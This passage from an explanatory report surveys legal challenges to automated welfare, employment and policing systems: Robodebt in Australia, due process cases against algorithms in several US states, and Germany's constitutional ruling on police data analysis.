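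Australia has no federal bill of rights, so Amato could not bring the kind of privacy claim that defeated SyRI. She could argue instead that the Act did not authorise the debt. Unlike the SyRI case, hers did not require weighing privacy against the scheme's benefits, so the government's expected savings were no defence. Her lawyers could also make the argument without any source code.

The court declared the debt unlawful in orders that the parties had agreed to, without a judge hearing argument on the point. Some reports, including Information Age's, said that the court had "ruled" the debt unlawful. The orders concerned a single debt, bound only the parties and set no precedent. Victoria Legal Aid told other recipients that their averaged debts were unlawful too. This was a sound reading of the Act, but those recipients depended on the government to apply its concession to them.

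The orders did not say whether averaging could count as evidence alongside other material, such as proof of a steady job. They also did not address debts based on payslips that people had sent in because of a Robodebt letter. They left open whether the government owed compensation for distress and whether officials had known that they were breaking the law.

### The class action and the first settlement

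The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on 19 November 2019, the same day the change of policy became public. The lead applicant was Katherine Prygodicz. The government had twice pursued her for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The case covered about 648,000 people. During the case, the government announced that it would withdraw the averaged debts and refund the money it had collected.

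The settlement Justice Murphy approved on 11 June 2021 added A$112 million, including legal costs. The government also agreed to court declarations that a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person had probably earned a constant fortnightly income. This wording did not rule out averaging for people whose pay was steady.

To judge whether the settlement was fair, Murphy had to estimate how the claims would have done at trial. The strongest was unjust enrichment, a claim for the return of money that the defendant has no right to keep. People who had paid averaged debts had good prospects on this claim, but the government had already refunded A$707.9 million by the time of the settlement, so mostly interest remained to be recovered. People who had never paid anything could not win on this claim, since the government had gained nothing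 at their expense.

Murphy also thought people whose debts were based on their own payslips or bank statements had little chance of success. They would have had to show that accurate information was tainted because an unlawful process had prompted them to supply it. The settlement paid nothing to the about 202,000 people who were in this position or had repaid no more than they owed.

The negligence claim was weak for everyone. Murphy doubted that the government owed recipients a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. The Human Rights Law Centre notes that he took into account the reviews and appeals already available under social security law. Those appeals had not stopped Robodebt, but they made it harder to argue that recipients should also be able to sue for negligence. Most of the losses in this claim were also part of the unjust enrichment claim,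 and damages for distress were uncertain.

Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare advocacy body, had warned the responsible minister about serious flaws from December 2016. ACOSS objected in *'Shameful chapter'* that the settlement returned people's money with interest but did not compensate them for the harm. Some objectors to the settlement had told the court of suicidal thoughts, and one mother said her son had killed himself after a demand for money he did not owe.

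### The royal commission

In August 2022 the government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. The commission found in its report of 7 July 2023 that officials had known of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit rules, advised that the rules required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with them.

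In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing. By early March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved it as part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

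The commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. It also found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. The commission said that Robodebt's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent by the beginning of 2017 and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then, but the government kept it for almost three more years.

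The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which investigates corruption in the federal government. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four did not. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) wrote that the investigation had found no corrupt conduct on his part and had cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

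### The second settlement

The royal commission published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class used them to seek permission to appeal against the first settlement, so that they could add a claim for misfeasance in public office. This is a civil wrong committed by an official who acts without legal power, knows this or is recklessly indifferent to it, and knowingly or recklessly harms someone. The new documents were relevant to the point on which Murphy had found little evidence.

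The parties reached a new agreement through mediation in July 2025, and Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of the A$112 million from the first settlement. Including legal and administrative costs, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million under the new agreement.

People who paid averaged debts that they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Others with averaged debts can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Members of either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The new settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. As before, people whose debts were based on income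 information they had supplied themselves receive nothing.

About 125,000 people registered, according to Garbutt-Young. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated on 21 October 2026, says that Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028.

Beach was much harsher than Murphy had been. He thought misfeasance was difficult to prove, but considered the case stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were known. He saw no real difficulty in holding the government liable if the claimants had proved misfeasance by individual officials. He made these remarks in deciding whether the settlement was reasonable, and did not find that anyone had committed misfeasance. Because the case settled, no court has had to decide whether anyone did.

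### The income apportionment ruling

Income apportionment, a lesser-known error, affected far more debts than Robodebt. Centrelink used this method from the early 1990s until 2020 when a person's pay periods did not match the benefit fortnights. It spread the income on a payslip evenly over the days the payslip covered, even if those days fell in two fortnights. The law before December 2020 did not allow this, because it required Centrelink to count income in the fortnight in which the person "first earned, derived or received" it.

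The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports more than 5.3 million income apportionment debts worth A$4.31 billion in total. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* gives the median debt as A$330, and in it ministers described the practice as a genuine misinterpretation of the law. Income apportionment was less crude than Robodebt's method because it used actual payslips and spread income over days or weeks, while Robodebt often spread it over a year. According to Rudge and O'Donovan, a sampling study found that recalculating the debts by another method reduced their total value by about 7%.

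The government conceded in 2023 that apportionment had been unlawful. The test case that followed was about how to recalculate the debts. Matthew Chaplin, a young casual worker in a grocery store, had mistakenly reported his income after tax instead of before. His payslips covered Monday to Sunday and did not show which days he had worked, while his benefit fortnights ended on a Wednesday.

One of Chaplin's payslips shows that he earned A$473.55 in the week of 4 to 10 August 2014 and received it on 14 August. A benefit fortnight ended on 6 August, partway through that week. Under apportionment, Centrelink would have spread the pay evenly over the seven days, counting A$202.95 in the earlier fortnight and A$270.60 in the later one. The department now proposed to count the whole amount in the later fortnight, when he received it. Chaplin argued that Centrelink could not count any of it, because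 nobody could establish when he had earned it.

In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services*, decided on 15 July 2025, two of three Federal Court of Australia judges accepted the department's method and upheld a debt of A$806.16. They held that the Act did not let officials ignore income they knew a person had received, and that officials could use the date of payment if the evidence did not show when the person had earned it. Justice Kennett dissented. He thought the Act gave a single correct answer for each fortnight, that the loss of documents could not change that answer, and that officials who could not establish it could not demand the money.

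Rudge and O'Donovan sided with Kennett. The majority had relied partly on a private-law principle that helps a claimant whose opponent's wrongdoing has made a loss hard to prove. Rudge and O'Donovan objected that Chaplin had not caused the gap in the evidence. He had handed over all his payslips, his employer had not kept records of the days he worked, and the department had waited years before using its own investigative powers.

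Chaplin appealed to the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, which unanimously rejected the appeal on 17 June 2026 in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services*. The court relied on the wording of the benefit rules instead of the private law principle. The judges read the rules as requiring officials to count income in the earliest fortnight in which they could be satisfied that the person had earned, derived or received it. They could not accept that Parliament had meant known income to be left out of the calculation entirely.

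This result is consistent with the concession in Amato's case. Chaplin's payslips showed that he had received the money, and the doubt was about which of two neighbouring fortnights it belonged to, whereas Amato's annual total did not show what she earned in the months when she was on benefits. The High Court of Australia also said that before officials demand repayment, they must reasonably form an opinion that a debt exists, using the available information and a correct understanding of the law. Robodebt would have had difficulty meeting that standard, although the judges did not have to consider that question.

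The case also repeated, in a milder form, the department's earlier disregard for tribunal decisions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the department's reading of the law, and the department announced that it would keep using that reading. The tribunal's president demanded an explanation. This time, however, the question was on its way to the courts, which eventually agreed with the department. That is a good reason not to make every tribunal ruling binding on the government, but it does not excuse a department that keeps losing in the tribunal and never asks a court to decide.

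### Parliament changes the law

Parliament passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* on 26 November 2025, before the High Court had decided Chaplin's appeal, which it had agreed to hear less than three weeks earlier. The Act retrospectively validates past decisions whose only defect was the use of apportionment. When officials make a new decision about income from before December 2020, they must assign it to the fortnight in which the person earned it, if they can identify that fortnight. Otherwise, they must apportion the income or, if that is impossible too, use the date of payment.

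The Act expressly excludes Robodebt's income averaging, which remains unlawful. But it shows that when a challenger wins because no statute authorised the government's action, Parliament can authorise that action retrospectively as well as for the future. Ministers had received advice in 2015 that Robodebt needed legislation, and they could have asked Parliament for it openly.

In return, the Act has generally required Centrelink to waive social security debts below A$250 since March 2026, with the threshold rising with inflation. It also lets people with apportioned debts apply for a payment, which Rudge and O'Donovan put at between A$200 and A$600. They consider this inadequate for most debts because it is based on average errors rather than each person's loss. They also warned that the scheme would make little sense if the High Court rejected the date-of-payment method, since the payments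 reflect the average difference between debts calculated by that method and by apportionment. The High Court's ruling removed that problem, and the Department of Social Services has kept the scheme open.

The Act does nothing for people with criminal convictions. Prosecutors have confirmed that 159 people prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023 had debts affected by apportionment, and earlier cases have not been counted. Rudge and O'Donovan argue that some of these people might have received lighter sentences, or not been charged, if Centrelink had calculated their debts lawfully. Anyone who accepts a payment under the scheme must release the government from all liability, and Rudge and O'Donovan fear this could also prevent an appeal against a conviction.

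## Due process rulings against automated decisions in US states

Deanna Amato and the other Robodebt claimants had to rely on the wording of a benefits statute, which Parliament could change. Claimants in the United States can also invoke the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of procedural due process, which no state legislature can override. Courts have applied this guarantee to software used to set disability budgets in Idaho, rate teachers in Houston, accuse unemployed people of fraud in Michigan and, in Tennessee, decide who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. In Arkansas, people who lost hours of home care won on narrower grounds, which concerned the state's rulemaking procedure.

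### The three factors

Due process does not require the same procedure for every decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Court set out three factors for deciding what procedure is due:

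1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a wrong decision, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Under the second factor, people who challenge software can use a high error rate as direct evidence of the risk, but they first have to find out what the rate is.

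### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho pays for care that allows about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year the state's health department limits what it will spend on each person. In 2011 it sent notices of reduced budgets, and several recipients sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The main ruling, *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), describes how the department set the budgets.

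An assessor visited each person, filled in a form of about six pages and entered the answers into a computer. For help with using the toilet, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The software began with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

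The claimants learned where these amounts came from through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question the other side's witnesses under oath. The state's research analyst testified that the department had started with 3,512 records of past participants and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The department built the tool from 733 records, about a fifth of the original set.

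The department replied that 733 records were enough to be statistically significant. Judge B. Lynn Winmill thought that even if this was true, so many known errors suggested that there were unknown ones too. More damaging, the department's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, and the department had never checked how many people this affected. It had once let staff reconsider disputed budgets, but the state had since abolished this review. Staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed, though this figure does not measure the tool's overall accuracy, since people with the worst budgets were presumably the most likely to complain.

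The only recourse left was an appeal, in which officials could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. No statute or regulation defined the phrase, and officials did not give reasons when they refused. At least 859 participants had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. A program manager testified that she was not aware of anything the department did to make sure that people without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal.

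Winmill applied the *Mathews* factors most clearly to a copyrighted booklet that assessors used to score a person's abilities and behaviour. They copied the scores onto worksheets and added them up by hand, and the totals went into the budget calculation. Participants could look at parts of the booklet but not copy them, and the department kept it out of appeal hearings.

The private interest was the care that a person's budget paid for, and a few points in the booklet could change that budget by thousands of dollars. The risk of error was substantial, because an assessor could misjudge an ability, miscopy a number or add incorrectly, and nobody could prove such a mistake at a hearing without the booklet. The opposing interest was mainly that of the publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, which said that copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers. Winmill found that the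 state could largely avoid this harm by disclosing only the scoring pages, under a protective order. Keeping the booklet out of hearings therefore violated due process.

The judge gave the department 90 days to submit plans for access to the booklet, a definition of "health and safety", a suitable representative for everyone who appealed, and regular testing of the tool. He also rejected, for the third time, the department's proposed letter to people whose budgets it had cut, because the letter might not tell them what evidence the assessor had relied on.

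The ruling went further than most due process decisions because Winmill held that the tool itself was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of property. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it. Winmill told the parties to work out a solution together and said he would impose one if they failed.

The parties settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new tool, aiming to deliver it within two years. It still has not done so, partly because the secret booklet problem recurred. A working group that included the claimants' lawyers had compared three assessments, and the department chose one called the Supports Intensity Scale. Nobody seems to have asked whether participants could see the user's manual until 2021, when the claimants' lawyers asked and the publisher refused. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties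 group that represents the claimants, a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

On 31 March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in civil contempt in its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). The department had missed a June 2022 court deadline after deciding on its own to delay the new tool rather than ask for more time. Winmill called the question close and ordered only that the department pay the claimants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". By then, a special master, an expert the court had appointed in 2024, was helping the parties choose a replacement tool. According to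 the ACLU of Idaho's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to put a fair system in place.

In the meantime, however, the settlement lets participants keep the budget they had under the earlier method if it is higher than the tool's figure. This probably helped people whose budgets the tool had cut more than the promise of better software did.

### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. The system compared the test score growth of each teacher's students with the statewide average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the resulting score to assign one of five ratings. Teachers with scores below −2 received the lowest rating.

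If a teacher's students fall 3 points short of average growth and the standard error is 1.6 points, her result is about −1.9 and her rating is "below". With a standard error of 1.4 points, her result is about −2.1 and her rating drops to "well below", although her students did no worse.

The scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal in some years. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

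The main evidence again came from discovery, much of it from the district's own answers. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and did not show them even to the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the underlying code than any teacher. The district had also told teachers that it would not correct an individual wrong score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith described this as a "house-of-cards fragility," because a teacher would need the data behind all the other scores to verify her own.

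The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers in an earlier case. The controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests, but their urine samples were destroyed before they could have them retested. A federal appeals court had ruled that due process required a chance to test the result, and that a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because chemists agree on how to detect cocaine, while the school district acknowledged a vigorous academic debate about how to measure good teaching.

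Houston argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Wisconsin had won with a similar argument in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a secret risk score used in criminal sentencing. Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher. He accepted that SAS was entitled to its trade secrets, but not that they excused the district. He wrote that if a public body bases high-stakes decisions on a secret algorithm incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone.

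Smith's ruling only allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and the parties settled in October 2017 before a trial took place. According to the union's press release, reposted by Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as a teacher could not independently test or challenge them. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district also paid $237,000 in legal fees. The district had already stopped using EVAAS in 2016 but had not ruled out returning to it. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended dismissals based on the scores in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

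### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm that allotted hours based on an assessment of each person. People with severe physical disabilities sued. They said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43% and left them without enough care, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

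The legal dispute was about how the state had introduced the algorithm. The Arkansas Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give the public notice of a new rule and a chance to comment. In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system, because the claimants were likely to win and faced irreparable harm in the meantime. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state's human services department had not given the required notice, and barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule.

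The department answered within days with an emergency rule, which the Act allows without notice in cases of "imminent peril". Nurses no longer had any other method for setting hours, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a backlog of 870 applications and 1,360 overdue assessments in a programme serving 8,800 people. Griffen blocked the emergency rule too, because recipients would have lost hours before they could comment (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018)). Two days later, he held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding 5–2 in 2019, holding that the department had complied with his original order when it adopted the emergency rule.

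*Ledgerwood* was therefore closer to the Robodebt cases than to *K.W.*, because the state lost for skipping a legal step. The claimants got an order quickly and did not have to prove that the algorithm misjudged anyone's needs. But the rulings left Arkansas free to adopt the same formula after a public consultation.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Until August 2015, the system could issue findings of benefit fraud without any human involvement. It compared claims with other information, such as employers' wage reports, and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to people whose claims it flagged. The software then followed fixed logic trees that led to a finding of fraud if people gave certain answers or didn't reply.

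Some of the accusations relied on income averaging, as Robodebt did. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged them over the weeks, so people could appear to have earned wages in weeks when they were out of work. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency attributed 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases to this practice, which the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed.

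The best-known error rate comes from an early, partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that it had found 93% of the fraud findings it covered to be wrong. The final figures, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), were lower but covered far more cases:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
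|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages amount to roughly 44,000 withdrawn accusations, and the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. It also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. Many people were therefore wrongly accused of fraud but not necessarily owed the whole sum. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but a 44% reversal rate suggests that sending cases the computer flagged to an investigator was a weak safeguard.

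Grant Bauserman had received benefits for about six months after leaving a job. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. On 30 September, three weeks after he filed a class action, it conceded that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the accusation against him because the agency sent it to an online account that he had stopped using after his benefits ended.

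The agency had returned the plaintiffs' money, so the main question in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) was whether they could also claim compensation. Four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that they could. Michigan's constitution contains its own due process clause but does not mention damages for breaching it. The majority reasoned that a right means little without a remedy, and held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenting judges objected that only the legislature may create such claims. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, would have kept an earlier test that weighed several factors, and thought it ruled out damages in this case.

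In its ruling, the court assumed that the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not find that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. The ruling still gave the state a strong reason to settle, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million.

A parallel federal case, *Cahoo*, went worse for the claimants, who sued officials personally as well as the companies that had worked on MiDAS. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2019 a federal appeals court let the due process claim proceed because the claimants alleged that the agency had cut off benefits and seized money without proper notice or a hearing.

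By the time the case returned to that court, the trial judge had refused to let it continue as a class action, and four claimants remained in the appeal. Discovery had helped the claimants in Idaho and Houston, but it hurt these four by showing that none of them had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had accused them after their payments ended, sent notices to their last known addresses or online accounts, and taken money only months or years later. No earlier case had clearly established that due process required more.

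In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to the last two officials. The majority still criticized MiDAS, writing that it made no sense to let a computer program decide whether someone had intended fraud or to spread income over a quarter. Judge Alice Batchelder dissented, arguing that the harm occurred when the agency declared people guilty and imposed penalties, often without their knowledge, and that a jury should have decided whether the officials were responsible. Her account better fits the experience of people like Broe, since a right to appeal within 30 days is of little use to someone who does not know about the accusation. But the majority's approach follows from qualified immunity, under which officials who use a new kind of system benefit from the lack of earlier cases about it.

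### Tennessee's Medicaid eligibility system

In 2019, Tennessee introduced a computer system to decide who qualified for TennCare, its Medicaid programme. The consulting firm Deloitte was the main contractor. The system used data on income, households and health to check whether people fitted any of Medicaid's many eligibility categories. A group of adults and children who had lost coverage sued in 2020.

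Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled for the claimants in *A.M.C. v. Smith* in August 2024. He found that the state's Medicaid system had failed to load the right data, assigned people to the wrong households and reached wrong conclusions about their eligibility. He held that the state had violated the federal Medicaid Act and disability discrimination law as well as due process. Under due process alone, the claimants would have had to concentrate on the notices and hearings. They could also challenge how the state decided eligibility because the Medicaid Act requires a state to consider every category under which people might qualify before it ends their coverage.

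### What due process leaves out

Procedural due process protects only what a person already has a legal claim to. Idaho argued that calculating a lower budget did not take away anyone's property, but the federal appeals court upheld the order against the state in 2015 (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). Houston teachers' contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs, but Tennessee teachers who challenged a similar SAS system had no such interest because they had lost only the chance of a bonus. The same limit would make it hard to challenge a system like SyRI on due process grounds, because SyRI marked people for investigation but did not itself stop their benefits.

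Claimants have also rarely succeeded in arguing that an algorithm is too flawed to use. In Houston, the teachers argued that the scores were biased and volatile, and so violated substantive due process, which forbids arbitrary government action whatever the procedure. Courts usually ask only whether a measure is a rational means to a legitimate end. One of the teachers' own experts agreed that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness meant raising test results, and Smith dismissed the claim because governments may use "blunt tools". He also rejected the teachers' vagueness and equal protection claims. In *K.W.*, by contrast, Winmill held the tool's unreliability against the state, but he dismissed the claim that Idaho's budget rules discriminated on their face against people with developmental disabilities.

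Suing the companies that build these systems has proved difficult too. The Houston teachers did not sue SAS. The claimants in *Cahoo* sued SAS and two contractors that helped develop MiDAS, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. FAST and CSG argued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that the claimants' losses could not fairly be traced to them and that the computer had not decided these cases entirely by itself. The claims against both companies were still pending in June 2023, almost eight years after Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings.

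## Police data analysis in Germany

American due process claims depend on the state taking something away from a person. Germany's right to informational self-determination applies earlier, when an authority collects or uses someone's data, even if the person never notices. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), decided on 16 February, the Federal Constitutional Court applied this right to software that links and searches police records. It held that the states of Hesse and Hamburg had let their police use such software on grounds that were too weak, but it did not object to the software itself.

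### What the Hesse platform does

In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. A year later, the state parliament gave the platform its own legal basis, section 25a of Hesse's police act.

Hesse's police records sat in separate systems, each with its own purpose and authorised users. According to the evidence the state gave in court, hessenDATA automatically took in data from three of them and updated it at regular intervals:

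- POLAS, an information system with law enforcement data;
- ComVor, which manages the files on all police proceedings;
- CRIME-ST, which holds data for future investigations.

The platform also used the contents of seized mobile phones, messages from an internal police mail system, and telephone traffic data, which show who contacted whom and when. The police could also request and add records from other German states, federal authorities or foreign countries and, with a court order, data from social networks. The platform had no direct connection to social networks and used no data from the domestic intelligence services.

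Section 25a let officers look for connections between people, groups, organisations, objects and events, filter out unimportant information, compare new information with known facts, and run statistical analyses. For example, an officer could search for the people, vehicles and addresses that appeared with a given telephone number in any of the files. 2,099 people had access to the platform at the time of the hearing in December 2022. They used it in around 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them to prevent crimes and 2,000 to avert a danger.

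Data on bystanders entered the platform mainly through ComVor. Its files include traffic accident reports and details of people who filed a complaint, witnessed something or were in a crash. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in these files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because a person became involved as soon as an officer documented anything about them.

Radio cell queries, which collect data on the phones in range of a mast, could add many more bystanders to the data. The federal data protection commissioner told the court that each query produced around 100,000 pieces of data, and his counterpart in Hesse said the results of the past two years were accessible. The ministry replied that the police used traffic data only to avert a danger, not for general crime prevention. But the law did not state this limit clearly, and the police were not labelling data by origin,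 so it was hard to see how they could reliably filter any of it out.

Hamburg passed a nearly identical provision in 2019 but had not yet used it. Its legislators replaced "data analysis" with "data interpretation", mainly to make clear that they did not want self-learning software to evaluate people on its own.

### Who sued, and over what

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil liberties organisation in Berlin, brought the cases together with other groups. Franziska Görlitz, a GFF lawyer, explains how such cases reach the constitutional court in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), an interview by Elina Eickstädt and Constanze Kurz for the news site netzpolitik.org. People must often go through the lower courts first, but they can challenge a statute directly if it allows secret measures, because they might otherwise never learn that the police had used it against them.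 They only have to show an increased likelihood that it will affect them, which is an easier test than the one the two writers failed in the SyRI case.

Five people challenged the Hesse law and six the Hamburg law. The court admitted their complaints only on the question of whether the laws set a high enough threshold for analysing data to prevent crimes. It did not review the power to analyse data to avert a danger, and that power stayed in force. It also did not decide whether the laws contained adequate rules on transparency, the reuse of wiretap data, or safeguards for artificial intelligence, because the complainants had not argued these points in enough detail.

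### Why analysing old data is a new interference

Section 25a covered only data the police had already obtained lawfully. The court still held that analysing this data interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, and gave two reasons.

The first is that the police use data beyond the occasion for which they collected it. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an authority may use its data as leads in later investigations if it is performing the same task and protecting the same interests. For any other purpose, the court asks whether the constitution would allow the police to collect the data again by similarly intrusive means. For example, if officers tapped a phone to solve a kidnapping, they could use the recordings to prevent a comparably serious crime, but not to catch a shoplifter. Stricter rules apply to data from bugged homes and hacked computers.

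The second reason hessenDATA is a special case is that the software can generate knowledge that was not accessible before. Purpose limitation alone would not have made it one, since detectives have always combined old files. According to the court, that principle dates from a time when people did most of this work and could only read and compare so much. Software removes that limit. The court accepted this as a legitimate aim, but pointed out that the police could then assemble profiles of a person's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search would produce. Such a profile may intrude on someone's life far more than collecting any single record did.

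This reasoning also rebuts the common defence that the state learns nothing new from data matching. Combining a hundred separate notes about where someone parked, whom they called and when they reported a theft can give a picture of their daily life that no single note gives.

### The sliding scale

The judges accepted the aim of preventing serious crime and agreed that the software could find information that less intrusive means would not find as effectively. As with SyRI, the outcome depended on the last part of the proportionality test, for which the court set out a scale instead of a single rule.

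How serious the interference is depends first on the data. It is more serious if the police analyse more data, or if the data covers bystanders or includes phone traffic, biometric data or information from secret surveillance. It is less serious if the law names the permitted files, sets deletion periods, limits the number of officers with access or requires them to add each file by hand. Analysing the records of many bystanders is less serious if the software finishes in seconds and the police take no action when it finds no match.

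How serious the interference is also depends on the method. A search for one name in several databases is a minor interference. An open search for unusual patterns, which does not begin with the facts of a case, is much more serious because it can cast suspicion on people who have given the police no reason for it. Results about dangerous places are less intrusive than results about individuals.

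The seriousness then determines what the law must require before the police may run the analysis:

| Interference | Danger required | Interests the analysis may protect |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger | Particularly weighty ones, such as life, liberty or national security |
| Less serious | An identifiable danger | Interests of at least considerable weight, including the prevention of considerable crimes |
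| Less serious | Something short of an identifiable danger | Particularly weighty ones |
| No deeper insight than slower manual work would give | Whatever the rules on purpose limitation require | Whatever those rules allow |

An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts, not just general police experience. The facts must indicate what kind of incident might happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and which people are involved, so that the police can largely confine the measure to them.

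Suppose a narrow law lets trained officers compare a name or number plate with the police's own files on burglary suspects. The law bans self-learning software, excludes phone data and data about witnesses and victims, and allows the software to show only matches. After three burglaries, a detective enters the plate of a van that neighbours saw each time and finds it in two older files. A clerk with enough time could have found the same files. Purpose limitation would probably be enough to justify this search.

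If the law also let the software trace the van owner's contacts through several databases, the search would be more intrusive. It might still count as a less serious interference, but the law would have to require either an identifiable danger or a threat to something as important as life.

A broad law, by contrast, might let the police run every case file, seized phone and radio cell query through software that looks for unusual patterns and ranks people by how dangerous they seem. A woman who reported a car accident near one crime scene, and whose phone was later near another, could appear high on the list. Such a law must require an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. A credible report that two known men plan to attack a particular railway station within weeks would probably meet this requirement, but a general rise in knife attacks would not. The police would then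 have to concentrate on the two men named in the report, which leaves little room for ranking everyone else.

Legislators can therefore choose between broad powers for a few grave situations and narrow powers for more ordinary ones. Hesse and Hamburg had given the police broad powers for ordinary prevention.

### Self-learning systems, predictions and errors

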